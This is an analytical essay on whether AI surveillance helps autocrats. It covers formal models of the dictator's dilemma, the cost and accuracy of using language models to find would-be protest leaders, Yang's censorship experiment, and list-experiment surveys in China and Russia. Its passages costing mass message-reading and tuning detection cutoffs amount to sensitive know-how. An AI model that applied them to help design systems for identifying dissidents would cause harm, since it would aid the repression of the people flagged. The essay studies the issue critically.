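Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, accept that repression hides discontent but question whether it makes the ruler less secure, because repression also makes challenges easier to stop. They open with the example of Nicolae Ceaușescu, the communist ruler of Romania. In December 1989 he was visibly shocked when a crowd that party officials had assembled in Bucharest jeered during his speech, and he was dead within four days.

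In the model, neither the ruler nor the opposition knows whether the ruler is popular. Both see a public sign of it, such as how a crowd behaves. A popular ruler always gets cheers. An unpopular one gets them with probability q, which rises with repression because more people fake their support. The ruler then decides whether to mobilise the security forces. Mobilising always prevents a successful challenge but is costly, though less so in a more repressive state. Finally, the opposition decides whether to challenge the ruler, and wins only if the ruler is unpopular and hasn't mobilised.

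If the crowd jeers, the ruler mobilises and there is no dilemma. If it cheers, the chance that the ruler really is popular is

p / (p + (1 − p) × q)

where p is the chance before anyone saw the crowd. Suppose p is 50%, and the opposition challenges if it thinks there is more than a 25% chance that the ruler is unpopular. The table shows what happens after the crowd cheers in three such regimes. The cost of mobilising is a share of what holding power is worth to the ruler.

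| Repression | q | Chance the ruler is really popular | Cost of mobilising | What happens | Risk of losing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 20% | 83% | 80% | No mobilisation, no challenge | 0% |
| Moderate | 60% | 62.5% | 50% | No mobilisation, opposition challenges | 37.5% |
| Severe | 90% | 53% | 20% | Ruler mobilises | 0% |

Under mild repression, the cheers are convincing enough to keep the opposition at home, so the ruler faces no dilemma. Under moderate repression, which is Ceaușescu's position in the model, the ruler could give up half the value of power to be certain of survival, but instead takes a 62.5% chance of keeping all of it. Under severe repression, the cheers mean very little, but mobilising takes so little effort that the ruler does it anyway.

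The most repressive ruler therefore knows the least and still survives, provided the security forces obey. Such a ruler wastes effort because of the dilemma, since the forces often mobilise against a threat that doesn't exist, but stays in power. This weakens Wintrobe's argument as a reason to expect very repressive regimes to fall.

A ruler can also ease the dilemma by holding partly rigged elections that an unpopular ruler could still lose. Winning one persuades the opposition more than a cheering crowd does. In the moderately repressive regime, the best-designed election would cut the ruler's risk from 37.5% to about 17%. *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (2025), the version published in the American Journal of Political Science, stresses that manipulating information in this way can allow more repression.

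Gehlbach and Luo (2022) went further in an earlier paper with the same title, arguing that the dilemma disappears if a ruler can adjust punishment to produce any level of self-censorship, because citizens then do what the ruler wants precisely when the ruler is badly informed. They thought rulers rarely have such fine control, but that propaganda could make up for much of its absence.

### What better intelligence does for the ruler

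In the main model, the ruler knows no more than the opposition. An online appendix to the published article gives the ruler a private source of information, according to *Calibrating the dictator's dilemma* (2026), an AI-written replication that found the article's mathematics correct. If this information is useless, the results are the same as in the main model. If it is useful, the ruler acts on both it and the public sign, and at some levels of repression the players' best strategies are partly random.

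The three regimes in the table show why the ruler and the opposition both act partly at random. Suppose surveillance tells the ruler exactly how popular they are, and the opposition knows this. If unpopular rulers always mobilised, the opposition would know that any ruler who hadn't mobilised was popular, and wouldn't challenge them. An unpopular ruler could then save money by not mobilising. But if unpopular rulers never mobilised, the opposition would challenge them. So an unpopular ruler sometimes bluffs by not mobilising, and the opposition sometimes challenges a ruler who hasn't mobilised.

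In the moderately repressive regime, perfect intelligence cuts the risk of losing power after a crowd cheers from 37.5% to about 10%. In the severely repressive regime, it raises that risk from zero to about 3.5%, because the ruler no longer mobilises every time and sometimes accepts the risk to save the expense. The ruler is still better off on average. At a risk of about 3.5% each time, a ruler who faced twenty such contests would have slightly less than a 50% chance of surviving them all.

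Better surveillance can therefore help a ruler without making the regime last longer. This result depends on mobilisation being costly, and the added risk to the regime shrinks towards zero as that cost falls. AI could add to the risk by improving what a ruler knows, and reduce it by making mobilisation less costly. Gehlbach and colleagues' main model can't represent this combination, because its single measure of repressiveness lowers the cost of mobilisation while making public information worse. According to the replication, this link is an assumption that later models could drop.

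### Silence as success and silence as ignorance

In Daymude and colleagues' model, the ruler wants people to stay quiet, while the ruler in Gehlbach and colleagues' model has to worry about whether quiet people privately oppose the regime. Which model better describes a state with AI surveillance depends on whether the surveillance reveals private views or only public acts.

In Daymude and colleagues' model, surveillance reveals only what people do. If a policy silences everyone, a nearly content population and one in which most people want the government gone both express zero dissent, and even perfect surveillance can't tell them apart. The ruler doesn't need to know the difference, because only expressed dissent harms the ruler in the model. But if a war or a succession struggle made the threat of punishment less believable, dissent could return, and the ruler would have no idea how much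 to expect. In Gehlbach and colleagues' model, this uncertainty is the only problem the ruler faces.

If surveillance could reveal private views, the ruler would know which of the two populations they governed even when people stayed silent in public. The ruler could then punish only the people they needed to punish to deter dissent, make concessions where discontent was growing, and mobilise only when necessary.

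People who know that the state uses AI to read their private messages will censor them, as they censor what they do in public. Surveillance deters people only if they know or suspect that it exists, but they will then hide their honest views unless they can't control what gives them away. One system is therefore unlikely to be equally good at deterring people and learning what they think. A state could put visible cameras in the streets and monitor messages secretly, but the messages would stop being a reliable source of information once people found out. It could instead infer people's views from behaviour they don't think to hide, such as their purchases or movements, though this is harder when the algorithm has learned from people who were already censoring themselves.

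Surveillance that records only acts can also mislead a ruler when people speak up. In *State surveillance and collective dissent*, Nandong models a government that watches its citizens partly to learn how bad conditions are. Citizens expect a better-informed government to repress more, which can create a climate of fear. But when they also have public information, some protest because they know the government is watching and want to draw its attention to political and economic problems. Surveillance then increases dissent and distorts what the government learns, because people coordinate what they show. On average, the government in this model represses less.

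## Tests of how well algorithms can find dissidents

To stop first movers before they start a protest, a government has to find them among the many more people who complain but would never start one. It needs the capacity to read what everybody writes and the accuracy to pick out the right people. Language models have made the reading cheap, but there is less evidence on accuracy, and it is less favourable to the government.

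### The cost of reading everything

If a government had a language model read 1,000 words a day from each of China's 1.4 billion people, the model would process about 2 trillion tokens a day. Companies price language models by the token, a piece of text that is usually a word or part of one, and 1,000 words is roughly 1,400 tokens. At 10 cents per million tokens, roughly the price of a small commercial model, this would cost about $200,000 a day, or a little over $70 million a year, which is about five cents per person per year.

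Human readers at 250 words a minute would need four minutes a day for each citizen, so the government would have to employ nearly 12 million full-time readers. China never had close to that many, so its censors and internet police could read only a small part of what people wrote. A 2012 study, summarised by Lantern, which makes software for getting around internet censorship, counted up to 1,000 censors at individual internet companies and 20,000 to 50,000 internet police.

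The price of the model would hardly matter to a large state. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) cites a Taiwanese institute's estimate that China spent $198.5 billion in 2019 on domestic security, officially called "stability maintenance". Running the model would cost less than 0.04% of that, and a model ten times as expensive would cost less than 0.4%. But collecting the messages, transcribing phone calls and acting on the results would cost extra, and Law thinks it is unclear whether AI has made Chinese domestic security cheaper overall.

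Before chatbots were widely used, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) warned that a language model could learn from a few examples to detect political dissent, which would make dissenters cheaper to identify. Xiao Qiang, who studies Chinese censorship at the University of California, Berkeley, later told TechCrunch that a leaked Chinese dataset he had examined was clear evidence that the government or its affiliates wanted to use language models for repression.

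### Looking for one person in ten thousand

Accuracy is a harder problem because people who would start a protest, or first movers, are rare. Suppose the base rate is 1 in 10,000, which would give China 140,000 first movers. Suppose also that a system catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

The system catches 126,000 first movers and misses 14,000. It also flags 1% of the other 1,399,860,000 people, which is about 14 million. The chance that a flagged person is really a first mover is therefore

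126,000 / (126,000 + 13,998,600) ≈ 0.9%

In a city of a million people, the system would flag 90 of the 100 first movers, along with about 10,000 harmless residents. For half of the flagged people to be first movers, it could flag no more than about one in 11,000 harmless residents.

These error rates are invented, and a government would struggle to measure the real ones. If the police detain someone before a protest, nobody finds out whether that person would have joined it, but leaving everyone alone to find out risks the protest the police were trying to prevent.

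### The calibration dilemma

A system like this usually gives each person a score, and the police choose a cutoff above which they act. Raising the cutoff produces fewer false alarms but misses more first movers. The table shows three cutoffs for the same hypothetical system, assuming that the scores of first movers and of everyone else follow bell curves with the same spread.

| Cutoff | First movers caught | First movers missed | Harmless people flagged | Share of flagged people who are first movers |
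|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 138,600 | 1,400 | 140 million | 0.1% |
| Medium | 126,000 | 14,000 | 14 million | 0.9% |
| High | 70,000 | 70,000 | 210,000 | 25% |

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, call the choice of cutoff the autocrat's calibration dilemma. A low cutoff produces many false positives, harmless people whom the system flags as threats. These people resent being flagged, and their cases make the real threats harder to find. A high cutoff produces more false negatives, real threats that the system misses, and gives the ruler a false sense of security.

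Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that better AI can't remove the dilemma, for three reasons. Dissidents are so rare that false alarms will always outnumber correct identifications. People also learn which signals the police look for and stop sending them. And local officials manipulate the data, hiding or exaggerating trouble depending on whether their superiors want stability or vigilance.

The first reason is weaker than it sounds, because although any cutoff trades one kind of error for the other, a better system makes fewer of both. Suppose the police run a second check on the 14 million people, just as accurate as the first and with unrelated errors. It would clear all but 140,000 of the harmless people while keeping 113,400 of the first movers flagged, so 45% of those still flagged would be real threats. In practice the errors would often be related, since both checks might flag someone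 for the same furious posts about a hospital bill. The second check would then help less, but the arithmetic doesn't rule out an accurate system.

Human review has a similar problem, according to Anastasopoulos and Lian, because alerts pile up faster than analysts can read them. How serious this is depends on how often the list of flagged people changes. If a file takes half an hour to check, 3,500 full-time staff could get through 14 million files in a year. A state that already employed tens of thousands of internet police in 2012 could easily employ that many. If the system flagged a different 14 million people every week, checking them all would take about 180,000 staff.

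The police can also search a smaller group, such as people with a record of petitions or protests. If that group has a million people and 5% of them are first movers, the same system would catch 45,000 first movers and wrongly flag only 9,500 people, so more than four-fifths of those flagged would be first movers. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI works much better when the state already has a suspect. The Moscow metro's cameras, for instance, identified the activist Nikolay Glukhin after he demonstrated alone in 2019.

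But searching only known suspects misses most of the first movers in this example, because the other 90,000 have no record. A government that relies on its files is most vulnerable to a protest started by people who have never caused trouble.

### When mistakes are cheap

A government could send an official to talk to each person the system flags, or stop them from buying a train ticket during a sensitive week. Such measures would let it avoid the disaster of imprisoning 14 million people by mistake. Having two officials visit each of those 14 million people for an hour would take about 14,000 full-time staff for a year. The visits could also deter people flagged wrongly, since someone who would never start a protest might still become less willing to join one.

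In the example, the state wrongly flags about 111 harmless people for every first mover it catches. The ruler still benefits if missing a first mover does more than 111 times as much harm as bothering a harmless person. Pan told Truex that Chinese officials' incentives lead them to accept many false positives to avoid any false negatives, and that they have tolerated even the consequences of mass internment.

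Whether the mistakes cause a backlash depends on how many people they affect. Pan thinks people will put up with surveillance if most of them experience it as less street crime and only a small share are wrongly targeted. Fourteen million people are 1% of China's population, but they have families and colleagues, and a system that flagged different people each year would eventually affect a much larger share.

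Anastasopoulos and Lian's main example of a backlash is China's Health Code, an app-based system that gave people a green, yellow or red status during the Covid-19 pandemic. A red code could confine someone to their home, and some people received one without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal. In 2022 officials in Henan province reportedly turned depositors' codes red to stop them from travelling to protest against banks that had frozen their money.

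This is weak evidence about the consequences of errors in a system that looks for dissidents. The Henan officials had picked out the people who planned to protest, so they weren't making a mistake. The Health Code also affected nearly everybody, and Pan attributes the blank-paper protests later that year to lockdowns that disrupted daily life for much of the population. A system that inconvenienced 1% of people might provoke much less anger.

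### Yang's censorship experiment

Repression may also make the algorithms less accurate. Frightened people censor what they write, so an AI system trained on their writing has few examples of the dissent it is supposed to find. Eddie Yang, a political scientist at Purdue University, calls this the "authoritarian data problem" in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*.

Yang tested this on censorship, where the task is to find sensitive posts. According to Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, Yang took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, and scored them with a Chinese social media company's political sensitivity model. According to Pluralistic's *The surprising truth about data-driven dictatorships*, the posts came from the start of the pandemic, before platforms had to censor certain posts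 about it. Yang treated them as examples of what people say when they are relatively free to speak. The company's model showed which posts would later be blocked, and so which ones a cautious user would learn not to write. Yang could then vary the amount of self-censorship in the data and measure how well a system trained on it performed.

Accuracy fell as repression increased. It fell furthest in a simulated crisis, when people stopped censoring themselves and said things that were rare or absent in the system's training data. Adding more posts from the censored platform made little difference.

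More data doesn't help. Suppose, for example, that 100 out of every 1,000 posts would criticise the government if people felt safe, but fear stops the 90 harshest. The system then learns from 910 posts, 10 of them mildly critical. Ten times as many posts would include 100 mildly critical ones and still no harsh ones. In a crisis, when the government most needs to find the harsh posts, they all appear at once.

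The experiment has limits as a test of premise 2, that AI surveillance can find or deter hidden dissent. It measured whether a system could find sensitive posts, which is easier than finding the people who would start a protest. It judged accuracy partly against the company's own model, which also makes mistakes. The early pandemic posts were freer than later ones, but the people who wrote them had grown up with censorship. If they were already holding back, the experiment would understate how much information repression destroys.

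Earlier work suggests that censorship changes what software learns. In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, Yang and Roberts (2021) trained word embeddings, which represent words as numbers based on the words that appear near them, on the Chinese encyclopedia Baidu Baike and on Chinese-language Wikipedia, which is uncensored but blocked in China. The two sets of embeddings linked very different adjectives to concepts such as democracy and collective action. Training on censored text could therefore distort how a system judges political writing, though a system that rates protest negatively may still be good at recognising it.

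### Ways around missing data

Adding foreign data is the best-tested remedy. When Yang added Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where people wrote more freely, the system became significantly more accurate, but it still did much worse than one trained on uncensored Weibo posts. *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (Yang and Roberts, 2023) points out that democracies thus supply useful data for repression elsewhere.

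Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, doubts that foreign posts can fill the gap, because people on Weibo use puns and coded phrases that rarely appear on Western platforms. He advises Chinese users abroad to write as plainly as possible so that censors can't learn the code from their posts. That might make the code harder to decipher, but Yang's system lacked plain criticism in a crisis, and these posts could help censors by supplying it.

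Developers train modern language models on text from around the world, which includes some of this foreign data but also propaganda. In *State media control influences large language models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues found across six studies that government control of the media affects what the models produce. But a model that repeats propaganda when asked about politics could still classify a post correctly if an official described what to look for.

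A government can also pay people to label posts. Law notes that foreign workers often lack the cultural knowledge to recognise coded criticism. Domestic censors have that knowledge, and in China they still make the final decision in ambiguous cases. Labellers can't supply examples of things nobody has written, but they could shorten the time during which a system misses a new slogan, because a language model may need only a few examples to find other posts that use it.

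One incident suggests that censors can react quickly to a surprise. In September 2025 a live microphone caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and living to 150. Law reports that a user of the messaging app WeChat then sent a colleague a joke about immortality. The joke vanished from the user's phone and never reached the colleague. Another user tried the phrase and got the same result. Blocking one phrase is much easier than understanding thousands of new ones during a nationwide protest, so the incident shows only that a gap in the training data can be brief when the topic is narrow.

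The third remedy is to rely less on words. Movements, contacts and payments are harder to fake than opinions, because people have to travel to work, talk to their friends and buy food. Anastasopoulos and Lian reply that people adapt to this too, by changing routes, leaving their phones at home or meeting in person. These changes are inconvenient and can attract attention, for example when someone who normally carries a phone everywhere leaves it behind on the evening of a meeting.

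Such data is better at showing whom a person knows than what they would do. Someone who meets a dissident every week may be a fellow organiser, a cousin or an informer. Training a system to tell them apart requires examples of people who went on to start protests, and a government that has prevented most protests has few such examples.

### Errors that confirm themselves

The historian Yuval Noah Harari argued in 2018 that concentrating information was a weakness of twentieth-century dictatorships, but that machine learning could make it an advantage. Farrell, Newman and Wallace argue the opposite in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022). They say a ruler's beliefs influence which data officials collect and what they tell an algorithm to look for, so the results repeat the ruler's prejudices while seeming objective. Democracies have biased algorithms too, but the people harmed by them can protest,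 sue or vote.

Their argument applies to a system that learns to find dissidents from arrest records. Suppose two districts have equally many dissidents, but the police distrust one of them and send it 60% of their patrols. If arrests follow patrols, 60% of the arrests will happen there too. An algorithm that allocates patrols according to arrests will keep the 60–40 split indefinitely, and each year's figures will seem to confirm it. If the algorithm sends extra patrols to whichever district has more arrests, the error will grow.

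Ordinary policing provides evidence of this. Pluralistic describes a study in which Kristian Lum and William Isaac used 2010 drug arrests in Oakland, California, to test PredPol, a commercial program that predicts where crime will happen. The program directed police to a largely Black, working-class neighbourhood, although survey data showed drug use throughout the city. When the researchers simulated the arrests that would result and added them to the program's data, it recommended the same neighbourhood more strongly. Political dissent has no equivalent of the drug survey, at least none that the police would trust, so officials would find such an error harder to discover.

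It is less clear that these errors would bring down a regime. Farrell later described the article's bold statements as "plausibility claims", and Yang's experiment tested only the part about censored data. Rulers also notice some mistakes. Xi Jinping presented China's campaign against rural poverty as a success for data and AI. He later acknowledged that officials had moved people into city apartments to improve the statistics, and he questioned the use of uniform numerical targets. In the model by Gehlbach and colleagues, even an ignorant ruler can survive the dictator's dilemma if the security forces are strong enough.

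AI could also reduce the bad information that governments get from the people who report to them. Roberts told Truex that a government that uses machines instead of human informants depends less on people whose interests differ from its own. A local official can leave a protest out of a report, but would find it harder to remove it from camera footage that goes straight to the capital. This advantage disappears if the same officials control the cameras.

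### What better models can fix

Roberts and Pan see censorship as a contest in which citizens and censors keep reacting to each other. Roberts adds that evasion gives the government a reason to expand surveillance, which leads to more evasion and eventually to resentment. Better AI lets the government react faster, but it can also help the public. Pan points out that the same models that sort through information also produce far more of it, and thinks nobody yet knows whether sorting will become easier or harder overall.

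In *AI-tocracy*, Cao, Li and Yue (2025) tested an automated censorship system sold by a leading Chinese internet company. They found that its decisions differed notably from those of human-led censorship. They also tried to disrupt the system with tricks for evading keywords, and examined how it treated calls for collective action and other political threats. They concluded that its main strength was profiling users and sorting information on a large scale, which supports other forms of control.

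Profiling people may be more useful for finding dissidents than censoring posts correctly. A profile can combine hundreds of weak signals, so one misread joke matters less. But a profile that is good enough to rank people for closer attention may still be far too inaccurate to identify first movers, because they are so rare.

Better models should make fewer mistakes with sarcasm, dialect and coded language. They can also use context that a keyword filter ignores, such as an earlier conversation or a photograph of a blank sheet of paper at a demonstration. They can't detect an opinion someone has never expressed in words or behaviour, or learn reliably from protests that never took place. Censorship built into the models is easier to fix. Pan once lost a conversation with the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek about visiting the Great Wall because it touched on Mao Zedong, but a security agency could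 use a version without that restriction.

A first mover is also hard to define by opinion alone. Granovetter's two crowds differ only in one person's threshold, so a system would have to measure thresholds very precisely to tell the crowds apart in advance. The police could avoid this problem by detaining everyone whose threshold looks low, but they would then detain many people who would never have protested.

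## Surveys and experiments with people who live under surveillance

People who hide their views from the police may also hide them from survey researchers. But researchers only need to know how many people hold an opinion, so they can let respondents answer without revealing their own views.

### How a list experiment works

The usual technique is the list experiment. Suppose researchers randomly divide 2,000 people into two equal groups. They show the first group three harmless statements, such as "I consider myself a sports fan", and ask each person how many they agree with, but not which ones. The second group sees the same three statements plus "I support the government".

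The first group agrees with 1.5 statements on average and the second with 2.1. Because people were assigned to the groups at random, the difference of 0.6 should come from the extra statement, so about 60% of people support the government. If 90% say they do when asked directly, about 30% of the population seems to be pretending.

Someone who answers "two" hasn't revealed whether they support the government, but an answer of "none" reveals that they don't. Researchers therefore choose harmless statements so that few people would reject all of them.

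### Hidden opposition in China

Carter, Carter and Schick (2024), in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, used this method to study support for the Chinese Communist Party. They ran two online surveys, in June and November 2020, each with about 2,000 people chosen to match the census on age, gender, income and province. The table shows how many people agreed with each statement.

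| Statement | Direct question | List experiment |
|---|---|---|
| I support Xi Jinping's leadership | about 95% | 65–70% |
| The government works for the people | 90–94% | about 65% |
| China's system of government is the best I can think of | 85–89% | just over 50% |
| I wouldn't protest, because I'm afraid | 8% | nearly 40% |

The figures for fear are not fully comparable. The direct question went only to people who had said they wouldn't protest, and they had to choose between fear and support for the government's policies as their reason. The list went to everyone, and a person could be both frightened and supportive. These differences could explain some of the increase from 8% to 40%.

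Carter and colleagues consider their estimates of support an upper limit, because people answering online may still worry that the state is watching. They note that support was lower on questions that mentioned the leadership less directly. But those questions also covered different topics, and someone could support Xi while preferring another system of government.

The surveys also suggest that the most repressed groups hide their views the most. When asked directly in June, members of ethnic minorities were slightly more likely than Han Chinese to say they supported Xi. In the list experiment, their support was about 20 points lower.

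Other researchers have found smaller gaps. *Making the List* (Nicholson and Huang, 2022) found that people overstated their trust in government by 5 to 14 points, and an earlier study by Wenfang Tang found a gap of only about 4 points. Carter and colleagues object that Tang's lists included statements the state could check, such as whether someone attends a sports match every week. *What We Know About Public Opinion in China* (Truex, 2025) concludes that surveys almost certainly exaggerate support for the party, but that the party still has broad support.

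### Putin's popularity and Castro's

*Is Putin's popularity real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2017) used lists of politicians instead of statements in Russia. In January 2015, people who saw the names of three party leaders supported 1.11 of them on average, while those who saw the same names plus Vladimir Putin's supported 1.92. The difference implies that 81% supported Putin, close to the 86% who said they did when asked directly.

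The team repeated the experiment between 2020 and 2022 and described the results in *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* (2023). The gap had grown to about 20 points, which could mean that Russians had become more afraid to admit opposing Putin. To check this, the researchers also asked about people Russians had no obvious reason to lie about, such as the former Cuban leader Fidel Castro and the former Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev.

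| Date | Politician | Direct question | List experiment | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Putin | 86% | 79–81% | 5–7 |
| 2015 | Castro | 60% | 51% | 9 |
| March 2021 | Putin | 63% | 40–44% | 19–23 |
| March 2021 | Castro | 56% | 34% | 22 |
| June 2021 | Putin | 69% | 46–48% | 21–23 |
| June 2021 | Brezhnev | 61% | 39% | 22 |
| June 2022 | Putin | 84% | 63% | 21 |
| June 2022 | Castro | 54% | 40% | 14 |

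Castro's popularity fell almost as much as Putin's when the researchers used lists, probably because people undercount when a list gets longer, whoever is added. Without the Castro comparison, Frye and colleagues write, they might have made strong and possibly very wrong claims about hidden opposition to Putin. They think he is probably about as popular as the polls suggest, though they can't be sure.

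Support for Putin rose by about 15 points between June 2021 and June 2022 on both the direct question and the list experiment. If the error in the lists stayed the same, the increase after the invasion of Ukraine was largely genuine. His approval was still 85–87% in 2024 in Levada Center polls reported by IStories (2024), but those polls used direct questions.

### How much dissent is hidden

Carter and colleagues conclude that people in China hide their views nearly three times as much as people in Russia, based on a comparison with Russian figures from 2015. The later Russian gap of about 20 points is much closer to the Chinese gap of 25 to 30 points in support for Xi.

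The Chinese gap could also be partly an error. Carter and colleagues ran several checks on their lists, but the ones they describe don't include a harmless comparison like the one with Castro. If their respondents undercounted as much as the Russians did in 2021 and 2022, only about 3 to 16 points of the gap would remain. This estimate is rough because the Russian interviews took place face to face, and an online list experiment in Russia made Putin look more popular than he was. Undercounting also can't explain why more Chinese people admitted to being afraid in the list experiment, since it would have lowered that figure too.

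Careless answers could contribute to both results, but they probably don't explain the whole gap. People who pick a number at random average 1.5 on a list of three statements and 2 on a list of four, as if half of them agreed with the extra statement. If half of all respondents did this, 95% support would show up as 72.5%, and 5% who were afraid would show up as 27.5%. In a separate test, about half of the Chinese respondents gave counts that didn't match their own answers to harmless direct questions, but leaving them out barely changed the results.

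Many people in China therefore probably hide their opposition, while in Russia the number could be close to zero. Kuran's explanation of sudden revolutions depends on hidden opposition, so it may apply better to China than to Russia. But the Russian government has stayed in power despite opposition that people are willing to admit to interviewers. In November 2020, only 63% of Russians said they supported Putin. The following February, weeks after the authorities had arrested the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, 20% said they supported Navalny. The lists gave similar figures. In such a country, surveillance could matter mainly by making protest more dangerous.

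Hidden opponents may also disagree about what should replace the regime, even if they join the same protest. Truex describes a study by Jee and Zhang in which about 42% of Chinese respondents opposed the current authoritarian system, but about half of those opponents also rejected multi-party democracy.

### The Hong Kong turnout experiment

Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Protests as Strategic Games*, tested in Hong Kong whether people become more willing to protest when they expect others to, as a cascade requires. A week before the pro-democracy march of 1 July 2016, they asked students at one university whether they planned to go and how many of the other students in the study they expected to go. Students earned a small bonus for accurate guesses.

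About 17% planned to march. The day before the march, the researchers gave this figure to a random two-thirds of the students. Those who had guessed too low now expected more of their fellow students to march, and those who had guessed too high expected fewer. Two weeks afterward, the researchers asked everyone whether they had gone.

| Original guess | Students who marched without being told the figure | Students who marched after being told |
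|---|---|---|
| Too low | 3.5% | 1.4% |
| Too high | 0.9% | 7.3% |

Students who learned that more people planned to go were less likely to go themselves, and those who learned that fewer planned to go were more likely to. A simple cascade would have the opposite effect.

However, only 37 of the 1,234 students marched. Among those who had guessed too high, 18 of the 248 who learned the figure marched, compared with 1 of the 113 who didn't learn it. The evidence is weaker for those who had guessed too low, with 8 of 585 marching after learning the figure and 10 of 288 marching without learning it.

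Cantoni and colleagues suggest three explanations. Some students may have stayed at home because they thought enough others would go to make the march a success. The students also believed that the government was more likely to crack down on a larger protest. Finally, going to a small protest shows friends more clearly how committed a person is. The researchers found some evidence for each but couldn't show which mattered most.

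Hong Kong's government tolerated the annual march. In a country where any protest is illegal, people expect a crackdown whatever the size of the crowd, so joining a larger one may be safer. Cantoni and colleagues also expect people to encourage each other more in a single uprising that will either bring down a dictator or fail. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out cascades like those of 1989, but it shows that a government can't always keep people at home by convincing them that few others will protest.

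The students also took part in list experiments, which showed how freely they answered direct questions. About 92% said openly that they had an unfavourable view of the Chinese Communist Party, and the list experiments gave almost the same result. But only 22% openly supported using violence to win political rights, compared with about 39% in the list experiment.

### How surveillance changes behaviour

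Murray, Fussey and colleagues (2023) interviewed people in Uganda and Zimbabwe for *The Chilling Effects of Surveillance and Human Rights* and found that state surveillance had discouraged them from speaking freely and meeting others. In a related study, *'I started seeing shadows everywhere'*, Stevens, Fussey, Murray and colleagues (2023) examined people in Zimbabwe who were under surveillance or believed they were. The state combined digital monitoring with older methods such as informers. Surveillance made people trust each other less and made it harder for human rights activists to organise.

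A report by the campaign group Unwanted Witness on seven African countries, including Kenya, Rwanda and Ethiopia, also describes self-censorship among civil society groups. These studies show how fear of surveillance works but not how common it is, because they concentrate on people with a particular reason to worry, and the most fearful may refuse to talk to researchers.

Experiments can separate the effect of fear from other differences between people. In an experiment in Zimbabwe cited by Carter and colleagues, Lauren Young made some participants mildly afraid and found that they became less willing to take part in dissent. The experiment did not test surveillance, however, and whether cameras would frighten people as much depends on what they think the state does with the footage. A more direct test would randomly change what people believe about facial recognition at a protest and measure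 who attends, but it could put participants in danger.

### Public support for surveillance

Some people want state surveillance. Surveys by the political scientist Genia Kostka found high approval of China's social credit systems, which reward or punish people and companies for their conduct. Surveillance could increase people's support for the government if they value it because they think it reduces crime or fraud.

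This support may depend on what people know. In *Information control and public support for social credit systems in China* (2022), Xu, Kostka and Cao told some Chinese students that the government could use social credit systems for repression, and these students became less supportive. Telling other students that the systems help maintain social order did not increase support.

Publicising the surveillance of dissidents therefore helps a government deter them, but could make surveillance less popular with everyone else. The government could partly avoid this by letting activists know they are being watched while telling the public about thieves caught through surveillance.

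Approval of surveillance is also hard to measure with direct questions, because the people who fear it most have the most reason to say they approve of it.

### Does surveillance hide dissent or reduce it?

If surveillance only hides dissent, people could protest again as soon as they stop being afraid. But if it also makes them less discontented or less used to acting together, protests might not resume even if the cameras were removed. Surveillance could change people like this in at least three ways.

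Surveillance could help a regime keep power by preventing people from forming a habit of protest. Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2020), in *Persistent Political Engagement*, gave randomly chosen Hong Kong students an indirect incentive to attend a march. These students were more likely to protest again a year later, although their political beliefs hadn't changed. A government that prevents one protest may therefore prevent some later ones, even if people remain just as discontented.

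Surveillance could also isolate people. In the same experiment, the effect a year later was strongest among students whose classmates had also received the incentive, which suggests that friendships help keep people involved. The loss of trust that Stevens and colleagues describe in Zimbabwe would weaken such friendships. People who have stopped talking about politics with their friends may need time to rebuild those relationships, even after the danger has passed.

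The third way is by increasing real support for the leader. In *Endogenous Popularity*, Buckley, Marquardt and colleagues (2024) gave Russians different information about how popular Putin was and found that this changed their support for him. They used list experiments to check whether people were only pretending, and concluded that the changes were genuine. If surveillance keeps critics quiet, a leader will look more popular, and some people may come to support the leader as a result.

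This support is easy to lose, because news that the leader is unpopular could reduce it. A cascade could then change people's private opinions as well as reveal them, and the opposition could grow to include people who had sincerely supported the leader. Surveillance would have reduced dissent while it made the leader look popular, but not necessarily afterwards.

The evidence that people under surveillance hide their opposition is more direct than the evidence that their opposition lastingly declines. The Hong Kong study followed students for only a year, and it measured what happened when people protested, not after years in which they couldn't. The Russian experiments measured opinions shortly after people received new information. Neither shows what happens to someone who grows up under constant surveillance and never hears open criticism of the government.

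### What surveys in autocracies cannot show

Surveys miss many of the people who matter most. Truex has never seen a Chinese survey that adequately represents Tibetans or Uyghurs, and online surveys include too many young, urban and educated people. He and Xiaoxiao Shen estimate that roughly 10% of Chinese citizens aren't comfortable revealing their attitudes towards the regime in a survey. These citizens are more likely to be poor, rural or less educated, so leaving them out distorts the results. In Russia, between 43% and 54% of people agreed to take part in Frye and colleagues' surveys from 2020 to 2022, and the rate was lowest after the invasion of Ukraine.

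Even a good list experiment is imprecise. In June 2022 the margin of error for Putin's support was 9 points in the list experiment and 2 points for the direct question. A margin that wide makes it hard to tell whether opposition is growing from one year to the next.

Comparing groups is also hard. If educated people report less trust in the government, they may trust it less, or they may be more willing to say so. Xiaobo Lü and Wenhui Yang found that researchers often can't tell in advance whether such differences in honesty will make an effect look larger or smaller than it is.

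Most importantly, people can oppose the government without being willing to protest against it. In June 2020, 22% of the Chinese respondents said directly that they would be willing to protest, but a hypothetical protest carries no risk. A survey of 2,000 people would also probably miss the few willing to protest first.

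## Measured effects of secret police and AI surveillance on protest

Surveys record what people say they would do, while other studies count actual protests and compare places with more surveillance to places with less. A simple comparison is misleading because police forces buy cameras and recruit informers where they expect trouble. A city full of cameras could have many protests even if the cameras halved the number. The better studies therefore look for places where surveillance differs for reasons the police didn't choose.

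### Facial recognition and unrest in Chinese cities

The strongest study of AI itself is *AI-tocracy* (2023), by the economists Beraja, Kao and colleagues. (The later study of censorship software by Cao, Li and Yue has the same title.) They searched nearly 3 million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found about 28,000 that police and other security agencies had signed with facial recognition companies. They matched these with 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020, taken from a database of events reported in news worldwide, and compared prefectures, the units of local government between the county and the province.

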